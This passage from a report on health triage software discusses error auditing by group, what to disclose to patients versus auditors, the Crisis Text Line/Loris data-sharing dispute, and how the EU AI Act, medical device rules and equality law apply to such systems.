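Confident people will object more often. The service should compare each group's share of objections with its share of missed emergencies. If older patients make up half of the missed emergencies but a tenth of the objections, the objection button isn't protecting them.

### What to tell people, and what to keep back

People who wait because software ranked them low deserve an explanation. An explanation also helps them correct mistakes, since someone who learns that the ranking depends on new weakness may mention a numb hand they had left out. But a precise rule is easier to game, as happened in Colombia when officials learned the formula for its poverty scores.

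The danger signs should be public, because honest people need to know what to mention and health campaigns already publish most of these signs.

| Publish | Show only to auditors and regulators |
|---|---|
| That software sorts requests, and what information it uses | Exact thresholds and weights |
| Danger signs, and what to do about them | Test messages for future audits |
| Waits in each band, including those of urgent people the software missed | Tricks that still work |
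| Error rates for each group, with their uncertainty | Individual messages and records |
| How to reach a person or object | Staff notes about suspected faking |

An individual explanation can be short: "Software put your request in today's group because you reported a cough and no trouble breathing. A nurse will read it by two o'clock. If your breathing changes, call an ambulance." This gives the facts behind the decision but not how close the person came to the threshold, because someone could otherwise submit several versions of a request and work out the threshold from the replies.

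### Crisis Text Line and Loris

A service can tell people how it uses their words without getting their consent, as a dispute in 2022 showed. On 28 January, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had been giving data from its conversations to Loris.ai, which sold software to help businesses talk to their customers. Crisis Text Line's founder, Nancy Lublin, had also started Loris. In an earlier post quoted by Truth or Fiction, the charity described itself as Loris's majority shareholder.

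The charity said it had removed anything that could identify texters, and that texters had agreed to its terms. According to The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data With For-Profit*, those terms were 50 paragraphs long and behind a link. The privacy group EPIC objected to the commercial use of such messages as well as the risk of exposure, arguing that this use "crosses an ethical line" however thoroughly the messages are anonymised.

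Crisis Text Line had also cited EPIC's earlier praise of it as "a model steward of personal data". EPIC replied, in a statement carried by The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022), that the praise was based on a discussion about sharing data with academics, not on a technical review. Anyone shown an endorsement of a triage system should ask what the endorser examined.

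The charity ended the arrangement within three days of the story. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) announced that the charity had asked Loris to delete the data and had added a plain summary to the top of its terms. It also said that Loris had not accessed data since the start of 2020. In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, Trujillo (2025), the charity's chief executive, writes that it made no money from the relationship and that an ethics board has overseen its in-house research since 2023. Texters can have their data deleted by texting DELETE.

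Texters must still accept the privacy policy before they can use the service, and a person in crisis is in a poor position to refuse. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, board member danah boyd (2022), who voted to create Loris and later regretted it, acknowledges that the board assumed nobody would read the terms. The post also defends using texters' messages to improve the triage software without their direct consent, because this could save another texter's life, but acknowledges that the signals the software relies on can be biased.

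That argument is persuasive for triage but not for customer-service software. Texters write to get help, and using their messages to rank the queue serves that purpose. Using them to improve the ranking for later texters is close enough to that purpose to be defensible if deletion is easy and outsiders oversee the work. For commercial use, the service should ask for separate consent after the crisis is over, or not use the messages that way at all. Services should not add more consent screens at the start, since about a quarter of Open Up's visitors refused its terms and never reached the queue.

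### The EU AI Act

The Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk in its Annex III. Point 5(d), as reproduced by Springlex (2024), covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending help, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples:

| System | High-risk under point 5(d)? |
|---|---|
| Alerts staff to life-threatening calls in a queue, while a human decides | Yes |
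| Prioritises emergency department patients without clinical assessment | Yes |
| Chatbot that ranks contacts with an emergency mental health service, without clinical assessment | Yes |
| Transcribes emergency calls without classifying them | No |
| Schedules medical appointments | No |

The examples come from the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, so they may change. A general practice's front-end doesn't fit neatly into one row, because it both books appointments and looks for emergencies. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that under the draft, one high-risk module makes the whole system high-risk. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules by calling its product a booking tool if part of it identifies heart attacks.

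The phrase "without clinical assessment" is puzzling because most triage involves some clinical assessment. Software that assesses patients clinically may count as a medical device and be classified as high-risk by a different route, which has a later deadline. A buyer should ask the vendor to state in writing which route applies.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. The new dates are in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the text:

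- 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices;
- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems already in use before those dates, if they are intended for public authorities.

Other systems already in use come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. A private service that installs a front-end in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, and would have a reason to put off improving it. The Act's transparency rules, which cover chatbots that interact with the public, have already been in force since August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

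From December 2027, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a listed system to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and appoint trained overseers with the authority to act. The organisation must also tell people that it is using the system on them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator. *Article 86* lets someone significantly harmed by a decision ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not create a right of appeal, although the consumer group BEUC argues that explanations must be good enough to let people challenge decisions.

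Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. *Article 27* requires the assessment to cover the groups at risk, human oversight and arrangements for complaints. The organisation must send the results to the regulator.

The Act does not require an independent audit of most triage systems. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* lists independent assessment among the duties for high-risk AI, but the supplier of a system listed under point 5(d) checks its own work. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* confirms that this procedure does not involve an outside assessor. If the system is also a regulated product, such as a medical device, it follows that product's procedure instead. A service that wants an outside audit will usually have to require one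 in the contract.

*Annex VIII* requires suppliers to register a concise description of the system's inputs and operating logic, along with its instructions for use, but not its thresholds or weights. Public authorities must register their use of the system and a summary of their rights assessment. According to ai-act-law.eu's copy of the registration rules, only entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go in the non-public section. The annex does not require anyone to publish how long missed emergencies waited, so a service would have to publish this voluntarily.

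### Medical devices and equality law

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing or monitoring disease. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can declare their own compliance, while riskier devices need an outside body's approval. A hospital should therefore ask for the device's risk class as well as its registration. NHS safety standards separately require both the supplier and the organisation using the software to record its hazards and name a clinician responsible for safety.

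US law exempts some software from device rules if it advises health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its advice. Software that advises patients directly can't use that exemption. However, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device rules against certain low-risk apps, including some that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest when to see a doctor. A triage app on the US market may therefore never have had an FDA review. Even a full review would not show how long people wait at a particular clinic.

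Equality law applies whether or not the software is a medical device. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a rule that treats everyone alike can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Services must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which is a legal reason to keep a route other than the app. Public bodies have to consider the effect on equality before they adopt a system. In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money.

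Auditors need sensitive data to find such discrimination. The Digital Omnibus lets suppliers and users of AI process data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only when other data is not enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. It does not require the services using the software to run these checks. Equality bodies can obtain the system's documents through the regulator, but the documents help only if somebody has measured the error rates.

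The remedy needs legal advice too, because a threshold that depends directly on race or national origin may itself be unlawful discrimination. Offering everyone an interpreter or a translated form carries much less legal risk.
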